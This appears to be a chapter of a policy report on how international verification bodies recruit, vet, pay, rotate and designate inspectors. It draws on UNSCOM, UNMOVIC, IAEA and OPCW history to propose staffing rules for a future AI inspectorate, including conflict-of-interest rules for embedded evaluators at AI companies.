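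Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy head from 1993, was on loan from the U.S. State Department. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he says that governments saw the deputy's post as American from the start. In late 1997, when Iraq barred American inspectors, a Russian member of UNSCOM's advisory board proposed a deputy for each of the Security Council's five permanent members. The board did not agree to this, but the complaint behind it was reasonable. The Soviet Union had made a similar proposal for the UN's leadership in 1961.

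The United States also had a hold over UNSCOM's operations. It flew a U-2 surveillance plane for the commission free of charge, and Duelfer put the cost at about $7 million a year. In November 1995, UNSCOM planned its first inspection aimed at the system Iraq used to hide weapons material. The plan relied on American help that did not arrive, so UNSCOM cancelled the inspection and went in the following March. Duelfer describes the cancellation as a way of putting pressure on Washington, and it worked, but an inspectorate that needs one member's equipment cannot set its own inspection dates.

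### What American intelligence did

UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but Iraq's declarations were false and the inspectors did not know where to look. UNSCOM therefore took intelligence from any government that offered it, and later began to collect its own. Scott Ritter, one of its leading inspectors, had been an intelligence officer in the U.S. Marine Corps. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project (1998) that he had also worked from 1988 to 1990 for the American agency that carried out inspections under the missile treaty with Moscow. According to TIME, Ritter persuaded the Israeli intelligence agency Mossad to supply scanners that could pick up the radio and mobile-phone traffic of Iraqi security units. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997, Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then led UNSCOM, and his colleagues feared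 that this had become too dangerous.

The United States took over the eavesdropping in 1998. Ritter, quoted in Vest and Madsen (1999), said that it allowed only people with American security clearances to take part. He called this a "perversion of mission". Vest and Madsen add that the British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand eavesdropping agencies share clearances with the American one. An operator from one of those countries could qualify, and the team would still look international.

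The most serious charge came from Gellman (1999), who reported on 2 March that for three years American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the UN teams to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. His sources were U.S. government employees and documents. By their account, UNSCOM did not know about this eavesdropping, had not authorised it and gained nothing from it. The Clinton administration had admitted using eavesdropping equipment, but only in cooperation with UNSCOM and only to find hidden weapons.

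Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anyone. According to a report reposted by Global Policy Forum, he called the stories in two American newspapers "without foundation in their salient section", and a spokesman for Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said Annan had no evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence. Butler's denial and Gellman's report can both be true, because the head of a body that neither employs its staff nor owns its equipment may not know what else the staff and equipment are being used for.

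Some of the story no longer depends on anonymous officials. Duelfer confirmed to the Yale-UN Oral History Project that UNSCOM had collected signals as well as pictures. He saw no difference in principle between the two, though he admitted that the Security Council "didn't want any part of this". Asked how much information went back to governments through their nationals working in UNSCOM, he replied, "Frankly, a lot." He also described Gateway, an office in Bahrain where the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia offered inspectors maps, equipment and secure meeting rooms on their way into Iraq. Chief inspectors decided whether to use it and whether to talk to its staff on the way out. Duelfer did not doubt that the four governments learned something from those conversations. The public evidence is weaker for the separate channel that Gellman described.

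In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the inspectors left, and American and British forces attacked Iraq for four days. Baghdad then refused to let the inspectors back (IPS, *Disarmament Report Gives Push to Monitoring Work*, 1999). The spying reports of January and February 1999 therefore did not stop the inspections, but they made it harder to restart them under the same name. The Arms Control Association wrote at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Iraq had complained of spies for years while hiding weapons material. Its complaints were self-serving but partly right, which made them useful to the Security Council members who wanted a gentler inspectorate.

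### What changed under UNMOVIC

In January 1999 the Security Council set up a disarmament panel on Iraq, chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim. The panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was eleven to none, with Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstaining. The resolution, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the Charter. They were to come from "the broadest possible geographical base" and receive technical and cultural training, and Iraq was to pay the full cost of the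 commission.

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's head. His organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) circulated that April, combined a permanent core staff with a roster of people it could call on, and the UN would pay both. People had to complete UNMOVIC's training before joining the roster, and they received UN contracts when called. UNMOVIC could still use experts paid by governments, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNSCOM's remaining staff could apply for the new posts but had to compete with other applicants.

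UNSCOM had given its chief inspectors three days of training in Bahrain and left everyone else to learn on the job, whereas UNMOVIC trained all its inspectors for several weeks. UNMOVIC also built a roster of people from more than 50 countries, appointed chief inspectors only from headquarters staff, and bought much of its own equipment. It could buy satellite images too, because commercial ones were by then sharp enough to show objects less than a metre across, but it still used some aircraft and imagery from governments.

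Under Blix's plan, the flow of intelligence "must be one-way only", from governments to UNMOVIC. Only Blix and a single office would receive it. The official in charge of that office would judge how useful a tip was and share sensitive material only with people Blix named. This stopped inspectors from making their own arrangements with their home agencies, as UNSCOM's inspectors had been free to do with Gateway.

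The rule still let staff go back to a government for clarification and tell it what would be of particular interest. If a staff member asked for pictures of one warehouse outside Mosul on one date in March, the government would learn where the inspectors were looking, and perhaps that someone had talked to them. A strict version of the rule would have a second person check each question and keep a copy. The rule also could not prevent interception. UNMOVIC concedes that a member state helped with the inspectors' encryption, and that keeping messages from Iraq mattered more than keeping them from the best code-breakers.

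In the autumn of 2002 the United States tried to bring governments back into the inspection teams. An early American draft of resolution 1441 would have let any permanent member of the Security Council ask for its own representatives on any team. Negotiators dropped the clause, and under the final text, adopted on 8 November, UNMOVIC and the IAEA kept the right to decide who was on their teams. Had the clause passed, inspectors bound by Article 100 would have worked alongside government representatives who were not bound by it.

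UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003. It judged that its mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. That is plausible, but the evidence covers less than four months, when an army was assembling on Iraq's borders and Iraq had strong reasons not to quarrel with inspectors.

Governments that can no longer choose inspectors by lending them may try to influence the hiring instead. A forum report from the Washington Institute argues that resolution 1284 gave the Security Council much more say in managing UNMOVIC than it had in managing UNSCOM. It adds that some Council members, wanting to placate Iraq, were pressing Blix not to hire experienced arms control professionals.

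### The case for lent experts

When an interviewer raised the charge that governments had planted spies, Duelfer asked, "Where do you find ballistic missile experts?" He said UNSCOM asked governments either for named individuals or for people with a particular skill, and in the second case the government chose the person. People with experience of making missiles or nerve agents mostly come from national security establishments. UNMOVIC also reported that few people had hands-on experience of mass-producing chemical and biological agents or loading them into weapons, and that they were confined to a very small number of states. A body that refused all such people would have inspectors who could not tell what a factory made.

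Borrowing inspectors from governments is also quick. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months of its creation. UNMOVIC had more than two years to recruit and train inspectors, because Iraq would not let it in. In UNSCOM's early years many governments offered their best people, though they became less generous over time. If an agreement on AI came out of a sudden crisis, inspections might have to start before the inspection body could recruit its own staff.

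Duelfer argues that lent inspectors are much easier to remove than UN employees. If a lent inspector shares information improperly, the head of the body can telephone the inspector's government and have him on a plane within two days. Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995 and told UNSCOM that Iraq had been paying one of the commission's translators. Duelfer was later certain that Iraq had also paid someone else on the UN payroll. But a defector's word would not have stood up in a staff appeal, so Duelfer could only move suspects away from sensitive work.

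This is a drawback of employing staff directly, and it shows that a UN contract does not prevent bribery. UNMOVIC's remedy was to let its head decline to renew fixed-term contracts. But World Bank managers had the same power over their consultants, who stayed silent because of it. A dishonest head can use easy dismissal as readily as an honest one. It would be better to let the head suspend a staff member's access to secrets immediately on modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence to end the contract.

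Former UNSCOM staff also had reason to say that UNMOVIC lost expertise because of the change of system. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced people. In 2002 it was so short of them that the division that ran inspections and the division that wrote reports for the Security Council competed for the same few chief inspectors. It is hard to say how much of this loss the ban on borrowed staff caused, because inspections had stopped for almost four years and many specialists would have gone home whoever was paying them.

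### What secondment means in law

In *Higgins* (1964), the UN Administrative Tribunal, which used to hear the UN's staff disputes, treated secondment as an arrangement among the lending employer, the receiving organisation and the employee. The employee works elsewhere for a time but keeps the right to return, along with any claim to promotion and a pension. Because all three are parties to the arrangement, no two of them can change its terms without the third's consent.

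Secondment can make an employee's job depend on his government, as the case of Vladimir Yakimetz showed. Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, worked for the UN in New York on a fixed-term contract that described him as on secondment from his government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet government service. His UN superiors thought well of his work, but the Secretary-General let the contract run out that December. The tribunal rejected his claim in 1984. It held that a secondment cannot continue without the lending government's consent, and that he had no right to expect a new contract.

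Yakimetz's supporters believed a government was deciding who could work for the UN, which Articles 100 and 101 of the UN Charter are meant to prevent. A review committee referred the matter to the International Court of Justice. In an advisory opinion of 27 May 1987, the court found that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. The court was not rehearing the case, so its opinion does not mean that the judges would have let him go.

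A government that lends an inspector to an international body can end the inspector's career there without giving an instruction. It can withhold consent to an extension, and it need not mention the finding that annoyed it. The loan agreement can limit this risk. The government, the body and the inspector should all sign it, so that nobody can later dispute whether the inspector was on loan. It should fix an end date, bar early recall, and allow the inspector to apply for one of the body's own posts when the loan ends, even if the government objects. These terms do not help an inspector whose family and pension are at home and who would rather return on good terms.

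### Staffing an AI inspectorate

Most of the people who could spot a disguised training run work for a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China. An AI inspectorate would therefore face the same shortage of experts that UNSCOM did. It might also borrow engineers from companies, and those engineers would return to their employers knowing how competitors arrange their machines. Each of the four arrangements could still work, but each would need different safeguards.

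Mutual inspection is a serious option for a treaty between the United States and China alone. Both have the experts, and each has data centres that the other wants to see. But each would assume that the other's engineers reported to an intelligence service, so the two governments would need to agree on a closed list of permitted measurements and use only instruments that both had taken apart beforehand. They would also need information barriers, which give inspectors the answer to an agreed question without revealing the secret data behind it. Before the inspectors leave the site, both teams should sign a record that notes any disagreement. This arrangement would suit counting chips and testing link speeds, but not judging whether a model is dangerous, because the two teams could disagree in good faith with nobody there to settle it.

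Lent experts would be most useful in the first few years of a body with many members. UNSCOM's inspectors signed a promise not to share information without authority, and Duelfer had "no doubt" that many of them did so anyway. The safeguards should therefore limit what a lent engineer can learn, and rely less on what she promises:

- The body chooses from several candidates and pays the salary itself.
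- Lent engineers design methods and test equipment at headquarters, and visit sites only under a team leader whom the body employs.
- Nobody on loan operates an instrument whose output the rest of the team cannot see.
- No government runs a briefing office on the inspectors' route.
- The share of lent staff falls each year, to zero by a date in the founding agreement.

Permanent employees would have the strongest protection from their governments, but their knowledge would become outdated faster than a nuclear inspector's. In 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed old knowledge to discover that the country was enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a technique that Tucker calls "nearly forgotten". But an engineer who left a leading AI company three years earlier might miss a new way of spreading one training run over many small sites. A body that relied on its own staff would need a computing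 cluster where half of them practised hiding a forbidden run and the other half tried to find it. It would also have to match the companies' pay, or come close enough that people would accept a few years of public service.

A core staff with a roster looks like the best permanent arrangement for a body with many members. The core should include the team leaders, the people who sign findings and anyone who handles intelligence. It should also be large enough to inspect and write reports at the same time. UNMOVIC's core was too small to do both. The roster would supply specialists in networking, cooling or chip design for a few weeks at a time.

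The usual conflict-of-interest rule bars roster members from inspecting their own employer or its competitors. If five competing companies employed most of the qualified people, the rule would prevent their engineers from inspecting any of the five. The body would have to recruit from universities, smaller computing firms, national laboratories without a model of their own, and people who had left the big companies. It could still use the big companies' engineers to build and calibrate instruments, as long as someone from outside the engineers' company examined the work.

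UNMOVIC's roster suggests that wide recruitment is possible for the simpler tasks. A competent data-centre engineer from Kenya or Chile could probably learn in several weeks to count chips, check seals and confirm link speeds. Testing a model's abilities takes longer to learn, and for some years most of the people who could do it well would come from the two states under most suspicion. The body could pair a tester from each of those states under a team leader from a third country.

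An AI inspectorate would also depend on governments' tips about undeclared data centres, so it would need Blix's rule that information goes from governments to inspectors but not back. Proposals to pass all inspection data to member states would abandon that rule. The inspectorate would need time to prepare. UNMOVIC had two years, but only by accident. The founders of an AI body could plan for that time by hiring and training the core staff as soon as states sign the agreement, before the duty to admit inspectors takes effect.

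## Recruiting, vetting, paying and rotating staff

Governments and companies can gain leverage over inspectors when a verification body recruits, vets or pays its own inspectors, or decides when they leave. They can often do this without breaking a rule.

### Merit, nationality and lobbying for posts

The treaties put competence first and geographical spread second, but governments keep pressing for wider geographical spread, often publicly. India called for wider recruitment in its statement to the OPCW's annual conference, *Implementation of the Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2025). In November 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for more openings in the secretariat for people from developing countries. The IAEA's General Conference has made similar requests for years, especially for senior posts.

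The requests seem to have had some effect on senior posts. Zhang and Inomata (2012), in *Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*, examined the agency for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, which audits how UN bodies are run. Between 2009 and 2011, the share of the IAEA's senior staff who came from developing countries rose from 30 to 39 per cent, while their share of all staff fell from 33.6 to 32 per cent. Governments may care more about decision-making posts, though two years is a short period to judge by.

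Governments also disagree about what a fair share is. The IAEA secretariat compared each region's posts with its contributions to the budget, and on that measure North America was 27 people short in June 2011. Meanwhile, 46 of the 151 member states had no citizen among the regular professional staff. A large contributor and a small state can therefore both claim to be underrepresented.

The OPCW's *Action Plan on Geographical Representation* (2023) mostly tries to change who applies. If fewer than 15 per cent of the applicants for a post come from any one region, the secretariat may extend the deadline and alert governments. Selection panels should include members from different regional groups, and all candidates should face the same interview conditions. Extending a deadline can bring in more applicants without lowering the standard. Alerting governments is riskier, because a foreign ministry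 that learns its region is short of applicants can put forward its own candidate instead of passing the advertisement to universities.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where inspectors gained their experience. The IAEA describes a class of thirteen new inspectors, from about 2010, that included a Nigerian who had worked for British Nuclear Fuels and an Indonesian with 20 years at his country's atomic energy agency. The Nigerian would count towards Africa's share, but a state worried about British influence might look at his former employer instead.

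An AI inspectorate would need staff of many nationalities, if only so that it could send a team without Americans or Chinese to a site in either country. They would be hard to find because so much of the expertise is in those two countries. A practical test could limit the effect of governments lobbying for their preferred candidates. Each candidate would search the logs of an imaginary data centre for a hidden training run, and examiners would mark the answers without knowing anyone's name or country. If 90 people applied for three posts and 12 passed, the body could use nationality to choose among the 12. Lobbying could then affect only the choice among those qualified candidates.

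The body should log calls about candidates. The OPCW's staff regulations (2018) require employees to tell the Director-General promptly if a government or another outsider tries to make them violate their duty of loyalty. An AI inspectorate could also require members of selection panels to report any approach about a candidate, including a friendly one.

### Vetting, and the American loyalty cases

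In the 1950s the United States tried to influence which of its citizens could work for the UN. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned American staff about links to the Communist Party, and some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed several of them. In January 1953 President Truman signed Executive Order 10422, which had American agencies investigate the loyalty of US citizens who worked for international organisations or had applied to. President Eisenhower added a loyalty board later that year.

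The American findings were formally only advice to the head of the organisation, who made the decision. But the United States was the UN's host and largest contributor, so the advice was hard to ignore.

In 1953 the UN Administrative Tribunal ruled in favour of eleven of the dismissed Americans. When the Secretary-General asked for $179,420 to compensate them, some members of the General Assembly objected, and the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay. In its advisory opinion of 13 July 1954, *Effect of Awards of Compensation*, the court held by nine votes to three that the Assembly could not. It reasoned that the tribunal was a real court whose judgments bound the organisation, and that control of the budget gave the Assembly no power to undo them. An inspector's right to appeal would offer little protection if the governing council could refuse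 to pay the compensation awarded.

Peter Duberg, an American employee of UNESCO in Paris, refused to answer questions from the US loyalty board vetting him or to appear before it. UNESCO's head, Luther Evans, then declined to renew his fixed-term contract, saying that the refusal cast doubt on his integrity. In *Duberg* (1955), the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also heard UNESCO's staff disputes, ruled for Duberg. It held that the head of an international organisation may not help to carry out one member state's policy towards its citizens, and that refusing to cooperate with the board did not show a lack of integrity. In 1956, the International Court of Justice upheld the tribunal's authority to decide this and three similar cases.

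Unlike Duberg, who was hired directly, Vladimir Yakimetz was on loan from the Soviet government, and he lost his case over a lapsed UN contract. This suggests that courts protect directly hired staff better when a government objects to them, but that protection does not help people whom a loyalty check has discouraged from applying.

An inspectorate still has to screen people. Iraq paid at least one translator at UNSCOM, and whoever inspects AI data centres will attract more capable intelligence services than Iraq's. The inspectorate can check degrees, former jobs and finances for itself, but only a government may know that an applicant once worked for its secret service. The safest arrangement lets governments supply facts and keeps the judgement with the body:

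- The body applies the same checks to every nationality, against a published list of grounds such as forged qualifications, serious crime, undisclosed government service and unexplained money.
- It asks the governments of countries where the applicant has lived for facts on those grounds, and not for a view on whether the person is loyal or reliable.
- A government has 60 days to answer, and the body treats silence as no objection.
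- The applicant learns the substance of anything adverse and can reply to it.
- A panel from several countries decides, gives written reasons and keeps a record of what each government said.

Some warnings will be true but too secret to explain. If the body acts on an unexplained warning, it gives the government a veto, but if it ignores one, it may hire a spy. One compromise is to hire the person but withhold the most sensitive work for a fixed period while the body makes its own inquiries. Governments could abuse that too, so the panel should publish how many unexplained warnings each one issues, because a government that objects to nine out of ten applicants from its own country probably has motives besides keeping out spies.

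### Shares, former employers and future ones

The OPCW's staff regulations bar employees from holding a financial interest in a business if their position would let them promote its interests or profit from it. Staff who deal officially with a company in which they hold a stake must disclose the stake at once. According to Zhang and Inomata, IAEA staff at director level and above file an annual declaration of interests, as do designated staff in finance, procurement, recruitment, oversight and legal work. In 2012, ordinary inspectors did not automatically have to file one.

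An AI inspectorate would need stricter rules, since a handful of companies would appear in most of its findings and a leaked finding could move their share prices. Every inspector should declare their own and their spouse's interests before starting work and every year afterwards. A ban on shares and options in companies that train large models, make AI chips or run large data centres is easier to apply than a case-by-case test. The ban should probably exempt broad stock-market funds. An inspector with $200,000 in a fund that holds 5 per cent of its money in one chip maker has a $10,000 interest in that company, and too little say over the fund to change what it holds.

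Shares in a private company are harder to deal with, because an inspector who used to work there may be unable to sell them. A blind trust would not help much, since she knows what went into it and the trustee may be unable to sell either. As long as she holds the shares, she should do no work on that company or its competitors. The same restriction should apply to an inspector who has a right to return to an old job.

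An inspector's future employers matter as much as her past ones. If she expects to apply to a company next year, she has a reason to be lenient with it now, even without a job offer. A cooling-off period delays when she can take such a job. The body should pay inspectors during this period, or it will mainly attract people who can afford to wait. If 29 inspectors left each year on salaries of $130,000, a year at full pay for all of them would cost about $3.8 million.

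A verification body cannot dismiss someone who has already left, so it needs another way to enforce its rules on former staff. The OPCW, for example, forbids former staff to disclose confidential information or use what they learned for private advantage. An inspectorate could pay the cooling-off money in instalments and stop if the person broke the rules, though a rich company could easily replace the lost money. It could also sue under the employment contract. Member states could do more by forbidding companies on their territory to hire recent inspectors and fining those that did, since large AI developers are few and have more to lose than an individual engineer. This would fail where the new employer was the government's own laboratory, because the state would have to enforce the rule against itself.

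### Advisers and evaluators with ties to AI companies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who summarise research for governments. Oweke reports in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments widely agreed the panel needed protection from large technology companies, yet four of its members hold their main jobs at American ones. The founding resolution did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure, so its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as administer them. On the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

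A scientific panel can tolerate some of these ties because other scientists can read the same research and dispute its summary, but hardly anyone could repeat an inspection of a secret data centre. An inspectorate should therefore have its conflict-of-interest rules in force before it hires anyone, and nobody who will have to declare their interests should write the list of forbidden ones.

In 2026, AI companies began to admit "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the American developer Anthropic says that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic has given embedded access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models.

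Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question them without revealing the redacted content.

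Shares and fees are not the only ties that matter. METR's *Featured Research* states that the non-profit takes no compensation for this work, but that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced which redactions it contested and how it designed the exercise, including an option for companies to withdraw silently. A treaty that gave inspectors a right of access would remove much of this dependence, because a company could not end their work by withdrawing its goodwill.

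Money is a more obvious problem with Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The World Bank had the same conflict over paid advice, except that here the assessed company chooses its assessor.

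Companies also decide how far to trust each evaluator. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest tier of access need approval to publish, while those at the two higher tiers do not. A new firm that hopes to move up has an incentive not to offend, much like a consultant waiting for a contract renewal. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" across the field. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October 2026. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports.

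### What to pay people who could earn far more

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an IAEA or OPCW inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and a senior AI engineer's at $500,000 to $3 million, but they cite no source for either range. On these figures, the engineer earns about four to 38 times as much as the inspector, which is too wide a range for setting a budget.

The ranges probably also measure different things. The OPCW follows the UN's salary levels, which are net of tax, and it refunds national income tax where a state charges it and reimburses the organisation. A company's figure is normally before tax and may include shares whose value could rise or fall sharply. If the engineer on $500,000 paid 40 per cent in tax, she would keep $300,000, a little over twice the top inspector's pay. There is still a gap, but at the lower end it is smaller than it looks from the headline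 figures.

An international salary may be competitive for the ordinary data-centre engineers who could do the simpler checks, so only the most specialised inspectors would have to be recruited from the most expensive part of the market. Raising the salaries of 20 such specialists from $130,000 to $500,000 would cost an extra $7.4 million a year, compared with $74 million for giving all 200 inspectors the same raise.

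To pay them that much, the founders would have to abandon the UN pay scale for some posts. Poorer member states and the inspectors themselves might object to one engineer earning as much as several inspectors. High pay also gives someone who could not earn the same elsewhere more reason to fear a manager who can end her contract, so it should come with secure terms of employment.

Short tours save some of the cost of hiring specialists. An engineer might accept a large pay cut for two years of public service but not for ten, and her knowledge would still be fresh when she left. But staff on short tours return to industry sooner and more often than long-serving inspectors, so they need a cooling-off period, which makes the tours less attractive. Rosters of on-call experts cost even less, though conflicts of interest limit who can join. A sensible approach would be to pay close to market rates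 for a small permanent group of specialists, use short tours for building instruments and methods, and call on the roster for occasional needs.

### How long inspectors should stay

The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation". Its staff regulations allow no permanent contracts and limit most service to seven years, with exceptions for locally recruited support staff and linguists. A first contract normally runs for up to three years. Extensions get progressively harder to get, and staff have no right to expect one.

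The reasons for such a limit are clearer at the IAEA, where professional staff normally serve five years and may stay for seven. The agency calls this "rotation", although staff leave the organisation rather than move within it. According to Zhang and Inomata, the policy brings in people with recent experience of laboratories and nuclear plants, and sends former staff home with what they have learned. It also opens posts to women and to people from under-represented countries. In one calculation, the IAEA found that employing two people for seven years each cost €76,000 less than employing one for fourteen.

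A fixed limit on service may also protect independence, since nobody can build a lifelong position by pleasing managers or governments. But the OPCW combines the limit with short renewable contracts, which create the same dependence on renewal that kept World Bank consultants quiet. An inspector who annoys a powerful state in the second year of a three-year contract will soon need an extension. A single non-renewable term, with dismissal only for proven misconduct or poor work, would maintain turnover without making inspectors seek renewal. It would also make hiring mistakes harder to correct, so the body would need a serious probation period.

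A shorter limit on tenure leaves a larger share of inspectors in training. Suppose a body has 200 inspectors, everyone stays exactly as long as the rules allow, and training takes 18 months. With a seven-year limit, the body must replace about 29 people a year (200 ÷ 7) and has about 43 in training at any time (29 × 1.5). With a ten-year limit, it must replace 20 a year and has 30 in training.

| Service limit | Replacements a year | In training at any time | Fully trained, if the 200 include trainees | Total staff needed for 200 fully trained |
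|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40 | 60 | 140 | 286 |
| 7 years | 29 | 43 | 157 | 255 |
| 10 years | 20 | 30 | 170 | 235 |

The last two columns count service from the day of hiring, so an inspector who serves seven years does only five and a half years of trained work. Resignations would raise all the replacement figures. The 18-month training period is also an assumption, and a generous one for simple tasks. The IAEA's introductory course took three months, though a new inspector also needs field experience before leading a team. Recruitment adds further delay. In 2011 the IAEA took an average of 15 weeks to draft a vacancy notice and another 23 to approve an appointment, so it had to start recruiting nearly nine months before it needed someone.

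Turnover is rarely as even as one-seventh a year, because staff hired together when a body is new also reach their tenure limit together. The OPCW (2003) tried to spread out departures by setting average turnover at one-seventh a year from 2003 and letting some early staff stay past seven years until the end of 2009, but the bunching came back. OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2022) records that 21 inspection team leaders would reach their limit in 2023, after the pandemic had left newer inspectors with too few inspections to gain the experience needed for promotion.

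Member states have responded by adding exceptions to the seven-year limit. Since 2014 they have let the Director-General rehire former inspectors. The 2022 decision allows this for up to three years if no other qualified candidate is available, and rehired inspectors may make up no more than 20 per cent of all inspectors. In November 2023 the OPCW (2023) permitted up to three one-year extensions for staff in no more than ten posts at a time. In March 2025 the OPCW (2025) allowed former staff to compete for a second seven-year term, normally after three years away, with at most 20 such people in post at once. The Executive Council is due to evaluate this change in 2027. Member states repeated in all three decisions that the OPCW is a non-career organisation, but the number of exceptions suggests that seven years is too short for this work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the limit already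 causes a "brain drain".

Exceptions to fixed terms also create favours, because inspectors who hope to stay have a reason to please whoever decides. The IAEA's Director General can grant long-term appointments. In 2011, about 40 per cent of professional staff held one, as did 54 per cent in the department that runs inspections. Zhang and Inomata heard of two equally competent people whom the agency needed, one of whom received a long-term appointment while the other had to leave without a convincing explanation. They recommended strict criteria and written reasons for each decision.

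For team leaders and the people who sign findings in an AI inspectorate, a single ten-year term looks better than a seven-year one. Engineers whose knowledge ages quickly could serve shorter fixed terms. The founders should give the first recruits terms of different lengths, say five to ten years, so that they do not all leave at once. Departing staff should overlap with their successors. Zhang and Inomata found that some key IAEA staff had left without handing over essential documents, which disrupted the work of whole divisions.

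### Moving inspectors between sites

An inspector can also grow too close to the people she inspects. In about 2010, IAEA inspectors generally travelled for up to 100 days a year and visited many kinds of plant, so few would have seen the same engineers every day. The thirty American inspectors who lived at Votkinsk watched every truck that left the missile factory, but they worked for a rival government, which probably kept them distant from the factory's staff. International inspectors who lived at an AI data centre for years would lack that distance and might start to accept explanations from people they liked.

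Moving resident inspectors regularly reduces this risk, but the team loses their knowledge of the site. Staggering the moves preserves more of that knowledge. A team of four whose members each stay for two years could replace one person every six months, so three members would always know the site. The newcomer could repeat a sample of earlier checks before seeing the old results, which might reveal honest mistakes and habits that had become too lenient.

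Rotation creates a further risk in AI, because someone who moves from one developer to another brings along the first one's secrets. The companies already worry about this, and Reuters reports that the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include banning them from working at two companies at once and having company employees observe them as they work. An inspectorate could instead bring resident inspectors back to headquarters for six months between competing sites. Some of what they had seen would be out of date by the time they moved on, though a secret such as an unreleased model's training method might well stay sensitive for longer.

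## The inspected state's right to refuse an inspector

A state may refuse an inspector, however carefully the verification body recruited and vetted her. In a procedure called designation, the body proposes a named person to the state, which accepts or refuses. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates both allow refusal, but they differ on what happens if the state doesn't reply, how late it may object, and when its refusals go to the governing council.

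### Designation under three texts

Most states' safeguards agreements with the IAEA follow a 1972 model called INFCIRC/153, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Under paragraph 9, the agency must "secure the consent of the State" to the designation of inspectors. Under paragraph 85, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The state has 30 days to reply, and the Director General may designate only people the state has accepted.

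The model has no rule for a state that never replies, so on a strict reading silence blocks the inspector. In practice, according to IAEA guidance for governments (2014), most states accept tacitly and reply only to refuse, and the agency treats silence as acceptance. But the guidance has no legal status, so an uncooperative state could still invoke paragraph 9.

The Additional Protocol is a supplementary agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, and 144 states had one in force at the end of 2025. Under Article 11, once the Board has approved an inspector, the Director General notifies the state, and the inspector is designated unless the state rejects her within three months. The notification counts as received seven days after the agency sends it by registered mail, so a state cannot extend the deadline by claiming that the letter never arrived.

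Silence also means acceptance under Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The OPCW sends its whole list of inspectors to every member state, and any inspector a state does not refuse in writing within 30 days is designated there. The 30 days start when the state acknowledges the list. It must do so immediately, but the annex sets no date after which the list counts as received, so a slow reply delays designation.

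States can also reject inspectors they have already accepted. Under both nuclear texts, a state may ask at any time for a designation to end, and the Director General must immediately confirm that it has. At the OPCW, such an objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state may not remove anyone from an inspection team once the OPCW has announced the inspection and named the team. The IAEA also names the inspectors when it announces a routine visit, usually a day or a week ahead, but its model agreement has no such ban, so a state with a week's notice could remove the enrichment specialist before the team arrives.

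| | Standard IAEA agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | 30 days | Three months | 30 days |
| Effect of silence | None stated; acceptance in practice | Acceptance | Acceptance |
| Later objection takes effect | Immediately | Immediately | After 30 days |
| Removal after notice of an inspection | No ban | No ban | Banned |
| Reasons for refusal | Not required | Not required | Optional |
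| Referral to the council | For repeated refusals that would impede inspections | As in the standard agreement | When the Director-General thinks refusals hamper the work |
| Visas | "As quickly as possible" | Within one month, for at least one year | Within 30 days, for at least two years |

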